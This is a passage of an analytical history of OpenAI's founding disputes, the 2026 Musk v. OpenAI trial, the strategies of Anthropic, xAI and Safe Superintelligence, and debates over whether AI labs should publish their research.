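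By December 2016, Musk doubted that OpenAI could do either. He told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people at OpenAI felt less urgency.

### The cost of keeping up

The founders' view of how much computing power mattered changed in 2017. In 2016 Sutskever wrote that large computer clusters helped but mattered less than ideas. In June 2017 he reported that researchers had learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, so a lab now needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors within a month or two.

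In July he set out what this meant in an email titled "The business of building AGI". He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought the hardware to build AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. In as little as four years, he wrote, a lab with the right algorithm could run enough computation overnight to have a real chance of "waking up to AGI". He expected finding that algorithm to take another two to four years. With enough money, he thought, OpenAI had a chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He also proposed securing an overwhelming hardware advantage, perhaps through exclusive access to chips from a startup called Cerebras.

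Few documents from any lab express the belief in a decisive moment as directly as Sutskever's email. He described AGI arriving overnight, in one place, with whoever was there setting the terms. He was also asking the lab's largest donor for money. Some of his predictions that others could later check were too optimistic, including that robotics would be completely solved within three years. But his technical reasons for the expense would have persuaded even a lab with no interest in the fate of the world. Google had far more processors, and OpenAI could not produce leading research without more of its own.

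The day after that email, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might not be now. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, from 2018 a company that also built hardware, and then a "government project" dated only with question marks. On August 11 OpenAI's program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

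### "An AGI dictatorship"

The founders next set out to form a company, and spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it. Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* reported Altman's later testimony that Musk first asked for 90 percent, and that the share he asked for came down but "always was a majority". In September Sutskever and Brockman drew up a share table giving Musk 51.2 percent, and Altman and themselves 11.01 percent each. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. According to OpenAI, he said on one call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

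On August 28, Shivon Zilis, the link between Musk and the lab, wrote down Sutskever and Brockman's concerns. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years, but not any one person having absolute control of AGI once it existed. They wanted an ironclad agreement that power would be spread out by then. Musk called this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company.

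He made a fuller offer on September 13. He would appoint four of the seven directors, and the other three founders would hold the remaining seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but he said this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his four seats would be a quarter of the total, which he called his minimum comfort level.

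But under another of Musk's rules, all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new member. On a board of seven, any two of his four appointees could therefore block every addition and preserve his majority. The offer may have been sincere, and Musk thought boards of sensible people hardly ever fought over votes, but it let people he had chosen decide whether his control would end.

On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They said they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire. But they admitted they had been careless about what control would mean if they succeeded, because taking success seriously had felt hubristic. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They noted that Musk said he did not want that control,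 yet insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job. They told Musk they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

Musk had made the same argument about DeepMind. He did not have to show that Hassabis meant harm, only that the winner's intentions would be the only protection anyone had. Sutskever and Brockman, his intended partners, were now making that argument to Musk about himself. They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why Altman, whose stated reasons had changed, cared so much about the title of chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

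The email deserves more weight than most of the founders' statements about danger, because sending it risked losing the lab's main donor. It also contained an unflattering admission that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept its senders from raising the problem earlier. Musk had already told his wealth manager in August to hold back his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post by OpenAI (2024).

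Musk answered nine minutes after the email arrived. He called it the final straw and told them to either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit. He said he would not fund OpenAI until they had firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

### Musk leaves

The truce lasted about four months. On January 31, 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla the previous June, sent him a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without dramatic action.

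Brockman's reply that night contains the clearest warning about racing in the founders' emails. He wrote that OpenAI should put increasing effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and should make clear that it would not destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end. He used the Cold War slogan "better red than dead" to mean that losing to a rival is preferable to a catastrophe. This contradicts the reasoning in Altman's first email, where the main danger was that the wrong lab would succeed.

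Brockman's warning was part of a plan for OpenAI to grow much faster. He wanted to build custom hardware and a massive data center, and to go from about 40 employees in early 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He thought OpenAI was uniquely placed to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. He put his remarks under the heading "Moral high ground", which he described as the lab's biggest tool. He may have been sincere about the danger, but he was also explaining to Musk how a reputation for caution would help OpenAI compete.

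Karpathy told Musk that the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", so that revenue from self-driving cars would pay for AI. He said that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google on its existing funding, and that publishing its research might even help Google for free. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and said that Tesla was the only path that could hope to rival Google, though the chance of becoming a counterweight was still small. OpenAI says that the merger would have given it an immediate billion-dollar budget, but that its team did not want to work at Tesla.

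A merger would have settled the previous September's argument in Musk's favor, since he ran Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla, arguing that Tesla owed its duty to shareholders. Musk left the board on February 20. At a farewell meeting, he told the staff to try to raise billions of dollars a year on their own and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

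Musk's private messages from then on show both fear of DeepMind and plans to weaken OpenAI. In texts from that February, he told Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI and said he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. He added that OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he focused on AI at Tesla. Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, which she called the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted he could do so meaningfully.

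In November 2018, Musk told Valve co-founder Gabe Newell that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight and hoped Tesla would have at least an outside chance to "keep Google honest". On December 26, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He also wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of one person, whose name OpenAI redacted in the version it published but which the trial exhibit shows was Demis, meaning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

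### The 2026 trial

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning the nonprofit into a business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that there was enough evidence for the case to go to a jury, and the trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. More than 20 witnesses testified.

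Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favors humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and answered, "An open-source non-profit". This story fits badly with accounts that place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in the summer of 2015, some weeks after Altman had proposed the lab and Musk had agreed to his whole plan. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, which would fit better, and Musk and Page had argued about AI more than once. But Altman's email gives a reason to compete with Google and doesn't mention an insult.

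Altman told the jury that OpenAI was founded partly because no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He said Musk had promised that his control would be temporary but would not sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman had a great deal to lose, and the published exhibits contain no record of the remark from the time. His account of the unsigned promise is easier to believe, because Zilis's notes from August 2017 record that the others were asking for such an agreement.

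The most damaging evidence about the other founders was Brockman's journal. In August 2017, during the founders' negotiations, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" He testified that a billion dollars would have made the blood, sweat and tears worthwhile. Local News Matters reported that his stake in OpenAI, for which he put in no money, is now worth nearly $30 billion. He also wrote in the journal that if the founders converted the lab without Musk, Musk could correctly say that "we weren't honest with him in the end". In another entry, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he wrote that if they were running a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie".

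On May 18, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the others. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that the lead lawyers on both sides acknowledged the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Musk said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers had also kept the word "extinction" out of the testimony of Musk's AI expert, Stuart Russell, so the jury heard little about the fear of extinction that had supposedly led to OpenAI's founding.

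The court therefore never settled what the founders had promised one another, and the documents are inconclusive. OpenAI's articles of incorporation state that it is not organized for anyone's private gain. In September 2017, Musk made his funding conditional on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit, and Brockman's journal suggests that he knew how much the assurance mattered. But Musk had suggested a corporation before OpenAI existed, had agreed in July 2017 that the nonprofit might no longer be right, and had his wealth manager register a for-profit company for the purpose that September. Musk testified that he knew about the early talks but that Altman had reassured him, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

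### Ambition, grievance and belief

Many people who followed the trial concluded that the founders' talk of saving humanity had been a cover. "It's power," Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, said in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. In this view, the founders wanted to run the most important company in the world, or to get even with someone, and used the idea of a decisive moment as a respectable reason.

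Musk's conduct suggests that safety may not have been his first concern. He had tried to buy DeepMind but lost it to Google. Each remedy he proposed for concentrated power would have put him in charge, whether through a majority of the shares, the job of chief executive or a merger with Tesla. While he was still OpenAI's main donor, he hired Karpathy away from it and told a Neuralink co-founder that he was free to recruit there too. When a young safety researcher at OpenAI warned him at a staff meeting that racing to AGI could be unsafe, Musk called him a jackass.

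But Musk also expressed this belief where it would have done little to hide other motives. He wrote about DeepMind just as anxiously to Neuralink associates, to Newell and to Zilis, none of whom he was asking to fund OpenAI. He gave about $38 million to the OpenAI nonprofit, in which he owned nothing. That was far less than the $1 billion he had said he would guarantee, and small relative to his fortune, but someone who wanted only profit or revenge on Page had more direct ways to pursue either. He later turned down equity in OpenAI's for-profit arm.

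Altman's motives are harder to judge. In August 2018 he told Musk that he did not plan to take equity, but might want some if OpenAI seemed likely to build something valuable that wasn't AGI. So his indifference to money depended, at least in part, on expecting AGI. Forgoing equity is weaker evidence that he didn't want power, since he did want to be chief executive and his colleagues couldn't work out why. He also didn't put outside restraint first, since his June 2015 plan postponed a public letter calling for AI regulation until the lab was under way.

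Sutskever and Brockman acted best in September 2017, when they risked the partnership by objecting in an email to one man's control. Yet Brockman had written in his journal that summer about his first billion, and both men admitted that the money had made them slower to speak. Both the email and the journal are genuine evidence of Brockman's motives.

The founders' belief in a decisive moment was probably more than a pretext, since they mostly held to it in private and when it worked against their interests. But it doesn't seem to have been their only motive, because Musk in particular would not accept limits on himself as readily as the founders demanded them for Hassabis. The belief explains why they wanted a lab to compete with Google and why they fought so bitterly over a small nonprofit, but it gives much less reason to prefer any particular leader. Someone who is convinced that somebody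 is about to control AGI, and who trusts himself more than the other candidates, can experience ambition as a duty, so other people, and perhaps he himself, will find it hard to tell the two apart.

Hoffman had heard the same warnings and met the same people. He pledged money to help DeepMind become independent of Google and paid OpenAI's bills when Musk stopped, but he ran neither lab. Although he also had commercial reasons, as one of the first investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm, his example shows that someone could take AGI seriously in those years without insisting on being the one to build it.

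## Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Three people who helped build OpenAI later started companies that compete with it. Dario Amodei, who led work on its GPT-3 language model, co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk, its largest early donor, launched xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two partners in 2024. All three had stopped trusting the people who ran OpenAI. Only Sutskever based his company's plan on the idea of a single decisive moment, and he has since come to doubt part of that plan.

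### Anthropic and the scaling curve

Amodei's confidence in AI came from experiments. In 2014 he joined the Chinese search company Baidu, where his team found that speech recognition improved steadily as they used more data, more computing power and larger models. He told the newsletter Big Technology (2025) that these "very smooth trends" had a big impact on him. Researchers now call such regularities scaling laws. At OpenAI he used 50 to 60 percent of the company's computing power to train GPT-3, at about 100 times the scale of its predecessor. Its ability to write code, summarize and translate surprised outside researchers.

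Amodei had trained the model, but other people decided when OpenAI released its models, how it deployed them and how it presented itself publicly. Jack Clark, one of a close group around Amodei, recalled that they spent half their time trying to convince colleagues of their views and the other half working. They began to leave in December 2020, and seven of them founded Anthropic.

The founders' explanations for leaving OpenAI have changed in emphasis over the years. In a July 2023 interview, published as Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said the group believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that scaling alone would not give those models good values. They also trusted one another. By 2025 he was talking more about the people he had left. He told Big Technology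 that a company's leaders have to be "trustworthy people", and that anyone who works for an insincere leader is "just contributing to something bad". His sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei said more gently, in a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) introduced, that they were "running towards something" and not away.

These reasons are compatible, but they all come from interviews the founders gave after Anthropic had become OpenAI's competitor. Some people at OpenAI thought instead that Amodei's focus on safety was a way to take control of the company.

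Nothing in the founders' accounts requires a sudden jump. Amodei expects smooth progress, but steep enough that people will misjudge it. If a technology doubles in strength every six months, then two years before it transforms the world it has only a sixteenth of the strength it will have then, and most people will think it has barely started. Someone who believes this will feel short of time, even if he doesn't expect one project to leap ahead of all the others. Clark recalls that in the early days the path felt "inevitable" because the group had already seen the scaling laws work.

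### The "race to the top"

According to Big Technology, Anthropic's early mission was to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would pressure other labs to follow, and publish what it learned except for the core technical details. Amodei calls this a race to the top.

The argument assumes that somebody will build very capable AI whether or not Anthropic does. It also assumes that a lab needs models near the frontier for its practices to have much influence, because new risks tend to appear in the newest models and because rivals can ignore advice from a company that has nothing at stake. Rivals must also have some reason to copy those practices, such as customers who prefer reliable models or employees who want their own company to match Anthropic's practices. Finally, the improvement in everyone's practices has to outweigh the harm done by one more competitor.

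Amodei's main example of copying is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on safeguards for more capable models. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he says of people inside other companies that publishing it "gave those people permission" to argue for something similar. When that happens, he says, "it doesn't matter who wins". Brockman used nearly the same words in 2018, but to warn that everyone might die.

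This argument is stronger for a gradual takeoff than for a sudden one, because rivals need time to notice a practice, debate it internally and adopt it. They could hardly do that if the whole transition lasted a few weeks.

The case for a new lab depends heavily on the kind of takeoff, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose three labs each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another, and a more careful lab with a 5 percent chance joins them. If AI develops gradually and all the labs end up with powerful systems, the overall risk is the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe. If the first lab to succeed takes everything, only the winner's risk counts. For this second case, the table assumes that every lab is equally likely to win.

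| Chance of catastrophe | Three labs | Careful lab joins, rivals unchanged | Careful lab joins, rivals' risk falls to 8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab's system counts | 27% | 31% | 26% |
| Only the winner's system counts | 10% | 9% | 7% |

In a winner-take-all world, a careful lab helps just by having a chance to win. If AI develops gradually instead, the lab adds to the danger unless it changes how its rivals behave, and it offsets the danger it adds only when the risk from those rivals has fallen to about 8.4 percent. Anthropic's public argument is about influence, which is what a lab would need to argue if it did not expect a decisive moment.

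The table leaves out speed, which critics of this strategy worry about most. A strong new competitor gives every other lab less time to test its models and draws more money and attention to the field. In the bottom row, the benefit of the careful lab disappears if the extra pressure raises each rival's risk from 10 to 12 percent.

The founders' history supports the critics. Amodei says that GPT-2 and GPT-3 began as a by-product of safety research. He and his colleagues had developed a way to train models from human feedback, but it didn't work on the small GPT-1, so they needed larger models to test it. Those larger models led to ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. The researchers were probably right that they could not study the method properly on a weak model. But the same reasoning will apply to every later generation of models, and each time a lab follows it, the lab advances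 the capabilities of AI.

Anthropic can reply that the models were coming anyway. Even if that is true, they might have come later, and a delay of even a year or two would matter to people who think safety research is behind. A stronger reply is that safety and commercial aims usually align. Daniela Amodei told her Stanford audience that businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue, do not want models that make things up or produce harmful answers. She said the two aims were completely aligned until recently. Anthropic also held back its chatbot Claude in 2022, when releasing it might have started the race sooner.

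She added that the tension is now "about time". Models are improving so quickly that Anthropic doesn't fully understand the risks before customers ask for access. In 2026 it withheld a new class of model called Mythos from general release because of what it could do in cyberwarfare, and she admitted that telling customers to wait was uncomfortable. In saying this, she concedes much of the critics' point, because competition reduces the time labs have to study the risks. A lab can delay a model more easily when no rival is about to sell an equally good one.

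Staying near the frontier also commits a company to keep spending more. In a podcast interview reported by The Decoder, Amodei gave the simplified example of a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 and earns $200 million in 2024. If the company spends $1 billion that year on the next model, it loses $800 million, even though the first model made a profit. A lab that stopped training new models could become profitable, but by its own argument it would soon lose its influence. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Big Technology that Amodei had promised to run a very small company. Schmidt had expected "a very interesting research lab" and now calls Anthropic a normal company.

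Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Huang had a commercial reason to object to Amodei, who had already called for limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about people who say AI is too risky for anyone but themselves. The charge misdescribes what Amodei has argued for, since a race to the top makes no sense without other labs to influence. But the strategy does require Anthropic to keep up with the leaders, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from trying to win.

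### Musk and xAI

In early 2023, Musk and more than 1,000 others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The letter argued that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (Fortune, 2023). On the day he launched xAI that July, Musk said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego).

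Altman had made much the same argument in his 2015 email to Musk, but it was weaker by 2023. Musk no longer faced one dominant lab, and Anthropic already existed for people who wanted a more cautious alternative to OpenAI. To justify another competitor on safety grounds, he needed a reason to think xAI would be safer than the rest.

Musk proposed to train an AI to be "maximally curious" and to seek the truth, because he thought such a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than people. But an AI could find people interesting without wanting them to do well, just as biologists find mice interesting and keep them in cages. A curious superintelligence might preserve some humans to study without giving them any freedom,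 or lose interest once it understood them. Musk's proposal also doesn't include a way to ensure that training produces the curiosity he wants rather than something that resembles it.

Musk also talked about xAI as an ordinary competitor. At a launch event covered in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023), he said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. According to xAI's own summary of the event, reproduced in a forum post called *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, he also said that competition keeps companies honest and that AGI would arrive in about 2029, give or take a year. Competition can keep companies honest only while several of them remain in the contest, so although he expected AGI soon, he was describing a much milder outcome than the "one ring" he had feared at DeepMind.

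OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, used this history against Musk at the 2026 trial. He suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk had set up xAI to make a profit. When Savitt asked whether that was dangerous in an AI company, Musk said it "creates some safety risk". He then agreed that xAI had that risk too, as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk's defense was that he had never opposed for-profit AI companies, only the conversion of a charity into one.

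Savitt was arguing for a client, but Musk's conduct in 2017 and 2018 fits his account. Musk wanted a majority of OpenAI's shares, then a merger with Tesla, and he left when he could get neither. With xAI he had a lab of his own from the start. In February 2026 he merged it into SpaceX, which was preparing to go public, and by July *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) was calling the lab SpaceXAI. A founder whose main fear was one person controlling AGI would have had little reason to put his lab inside another company he ran. Belief in a decisive moment may explain why Musk was unwilling to stay out of AI, but rivalry with OpenAI and the boom that followed ChatGPT explain more about the company he built.

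### The straight shot

In 2017 Sutskever wrote of a lab that might run its computers overnight and wake up to AGI. In November 2023 he was one of the OpenAI directors who tried to remove Altman. He later apologized, and he left OpenAI in May 2024. The next month he announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, promising "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as Fortune (2024) reported. The company would release nothing until it had a safe superintelligence. According to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*, by "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety rather than the moderation of offensive content.

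SSI's plan expresses the belief in a decisive moment more purely than any other lab's. It gives up sales, users and the lessons of earlier releases, and relies entirely on one system. The plan resembles the secluded research center that Hassabis imagined, where scientists could work without commercial pressure. But refusing to sell products only removes pressure from customers. Other labs can still reach superintelligence first, so the plan also depends on SSI having an idea that they lack.

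In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out", because models still generalize far less reliably than people do. He gave the example of a teenager, who learns to drive in about ten hours. He would not describe his own approach, but he argued that SSI could afford to test it. SSI had raised $3 billion, and although its competitors had far more, they spent much of it on serving users, paying sales staff and developing product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that large labs divide their computing power among many projects.

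When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence, Sutskever said, "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, because it forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time, and because there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do doesn't compare to watching an AI do it.

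Sutskever made two separate statements about gradual release, and reports that he had moved toward it fail to distinguish them. He said that even a straight shot would include a gradual release, since "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan". This concerns how SSI would introduce a superintelligence it had already built, and he didn't present it as a new view. He also said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". That means showing people systems before the most powerful ones exist, which is close to the approach of the labs he had wanted to avoid imitating. He said only that this change "may back-propagate" into the company's plans, and he did not announce a product or say that SSI would release a weaker model first.

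His reason was that people, including most AI researchers, cannot imagine systems much more powerful than the ones they use. He expected that once AI felt powerful, companies would become more paranoid about safety and governments would want to act. A lab that kept its work hidden until the end would deprive everyone of that warning. Patel offered another reason, that engineers made airplanes and the Linux operating system safer mostly by using them and correcting the failures. Both reasons are much stronger if the world has years to respond than if the first superintelligence takes over at once.

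Sutskever had also come to see the decisive moment as less abrupt. He compared a superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, so its deployment would be a period of trial and error. He expected such systems in 5 to 20 years. In 2017 he had hoped that one lab could set the conditions under which AGI was born, but he now thought several companies would probably build these systems at roughly the same time. They would then compete by specializing, because a company that had spent heavily on becoming excellent at one kind of work would be hard to catch. He still thought that an AI running on a continent-sized cluster of computers could be dangerously powerful, and he wanted some way to cap that power.

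SSI has not changed its public position to match Sutskever's. In July 2026, eight months after the interview, Nvidia (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to new chips that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. The announcement still describes SSI as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product". In it, Sutskever said that the company had research "worthy of scaling up". Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its 'closely guarded research'* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the investment at $5 billion.

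In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI's first product might be close, but none appeared that month. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a forecast from that autumn, found that SSI had about 50 employees and had published no model, product or paper in more than two years. The forecast put the chance of any release or announcement before 2027 at 8 percent, down from 38 percent in August.

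SSI's two years without revenue are weaker evidence of Sutskever's sincerity than they would normally be, because investors valued the company at $32 billion in 2025 without a product, and a disappointing first model could have lowered that figure. His refusal to sell is stronger evidence. Meta offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at that valuation, and he turned it down, although Gross left for Meta and, as Sutskever put it, "a lot of near-term liquidity". Nvidia's money lets SSI put off choosing between its original plan and Sutskever's newer view for a good while longer.

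## Secrecy and the limits on publishing research

Safe Superintelligence has published no research. By contrast, when Sutskever's previous lab, OpenAI, launched in December 2015, Altman told an interviewer that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Three weeks later, Sutskever privately told his fellow founders that they should publish less as they got closer to building AI.

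### Why a hard takeoff favors secrecy

The argument for secrecy assumes that takeoff will be hard, so that the first advanced AI settles the outcome, and that a safe AI takes longer to build than an unsafe one. Scott Alexander argued from both assumptions in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which he posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, within a week of OpenAI's launch. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because he skips the tests. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his results, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

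Suppose a careful team is L months ahead of the nearest careless one and needs S more months to make its system safe. It can finish safely before the other team only if L is greater than S. Publishing everything cuts L to the time a rival needs to copy the work and run it. If that takes two months and the safety work takes six, the careless team will finish four months before the careful one.

Publishing also increases the number of teams that could build the system. If each team independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 41 percent with five teams and 88 percent with twenty.

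Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if AI moves slowly from below human ability to above it. Many people would then have AIs of about the same strength, and the main worry would be who controlled them. But he thought mistakenly choosing openness would be far worse than mistakenly choosing secrecy, because a careless builder might end the human race, while a government could break up a company that monopolized AI. He did not explain how outsiders would tell Dr. Good from Dr. Amoral if both worked in secret.

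Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he wanted overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. He also thought the speed of takeoff depended on how much computing the first human-level AI would need. If it needs a great deal, a published algorithm is of little use to a lone fanatic but useful to organizations with large data centers, most of which are a lab's commercial rivals. A lab therefore has both safety and commercial reasons to hide its methods from these companies, which makes its motive hard to identify.

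### The emails of January 2, 2016

On January 2, 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, then brought up the interviews in which Musk and Altman had been praising open-source AI. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the trial exhibit, which names Hassabis as the sender.

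Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders six minutes later. Sutskever summarized the essay accurately and did not argue against it. He wrote that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". As AI got closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the lab's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" within five minutes, less than an hour after Hassabis had written.

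Sutskever had little reason to pose in this email, since he was writing only to colleagues and asking them for nothing. He described a hard takeoff as possible, without predicting one, but was willing to plan around it. Altman and Musk publicly defended openness as a way to spread power, while Sutskever privately justified it as a help with hiring. If hiring was the reason, OpenAI could stop being open once it no longer needed openness to attract people, whether or not its research had become dangerous.

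The founders did not entirely conceal this plan. In a draft answer for *Wired* that March, Brockman wrote that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later. However, none of the founders wrote down how close AI had to be before the lab stopped sharing its research, or who would decide.

Hassabis had a competitive interest in OpenAI being less open, because it was recruiting from the same small group of researchers as DeepMind and openness made it more attractive to them. But openness would also give DeepMind OpenAI's results for free, as Karpathy pointed out two years later, so it is unclear whether more secrecy at OpenAI would have helped or hurt DeepMind. Hassabis's warning may well have been sincere.

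In March 2024, OpenAI used the exchange against Musk as proof that he had never understood its mission to require open-sourcing AGI. The exchange supports that claim, but the main text of OpenAI's post ends the quotation just before the words about recruitment. This makes a decision that was partly about hiring look like one made purely on principle.

### Bostrom on openness that a lab can withdraw

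In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom examined the question at length. He separated the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. He thanked Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, among others, for comments on the paper.

He thought openness would make the control problem harder. If every lab has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them approach the finish at about the same time. The leader would then lose its place if it paused for safety work or used a safety method that made its AI run a hundred times slower.

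The effect of openness on who would control AI was less clear. OpenAI's stated aim was to keep a small group from monopolizing AI's benefits, and openness makes such a monopoly less likely. But if computers are already fast enough and only one idea is missing, publishing everything else lets a very small team add that idea and win. A closed race favors large organizations, because each team has to discover everything itself. Bostrom also doubted Brockman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check, because AIs built from the same published code might share the same flaw. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI's published results made it easier for others to become close competitors to DeepMind, including some who might care less about safety.

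Bostrom saw a case for starting open and closing later. Anything a lab publishes decades before advanced AI would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness has little downside. But if a lab can reverse its openness, the policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share advanced AI. The founders' emails were still private when Bostrom wrote, but his objection applies directly to Sutskever's plan, which was for OpenAI to share its work while it was least powerful and keep the right to stop when sharing would matter most.

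Bostrom considered it clearly good to publish safety techniques, as long as they did not reveal too much else, and generally good to be open about a lab's goals and governance. He thought openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare but might intensify the race.

### MIRI closes its research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, adopted a stricter policy in 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety.

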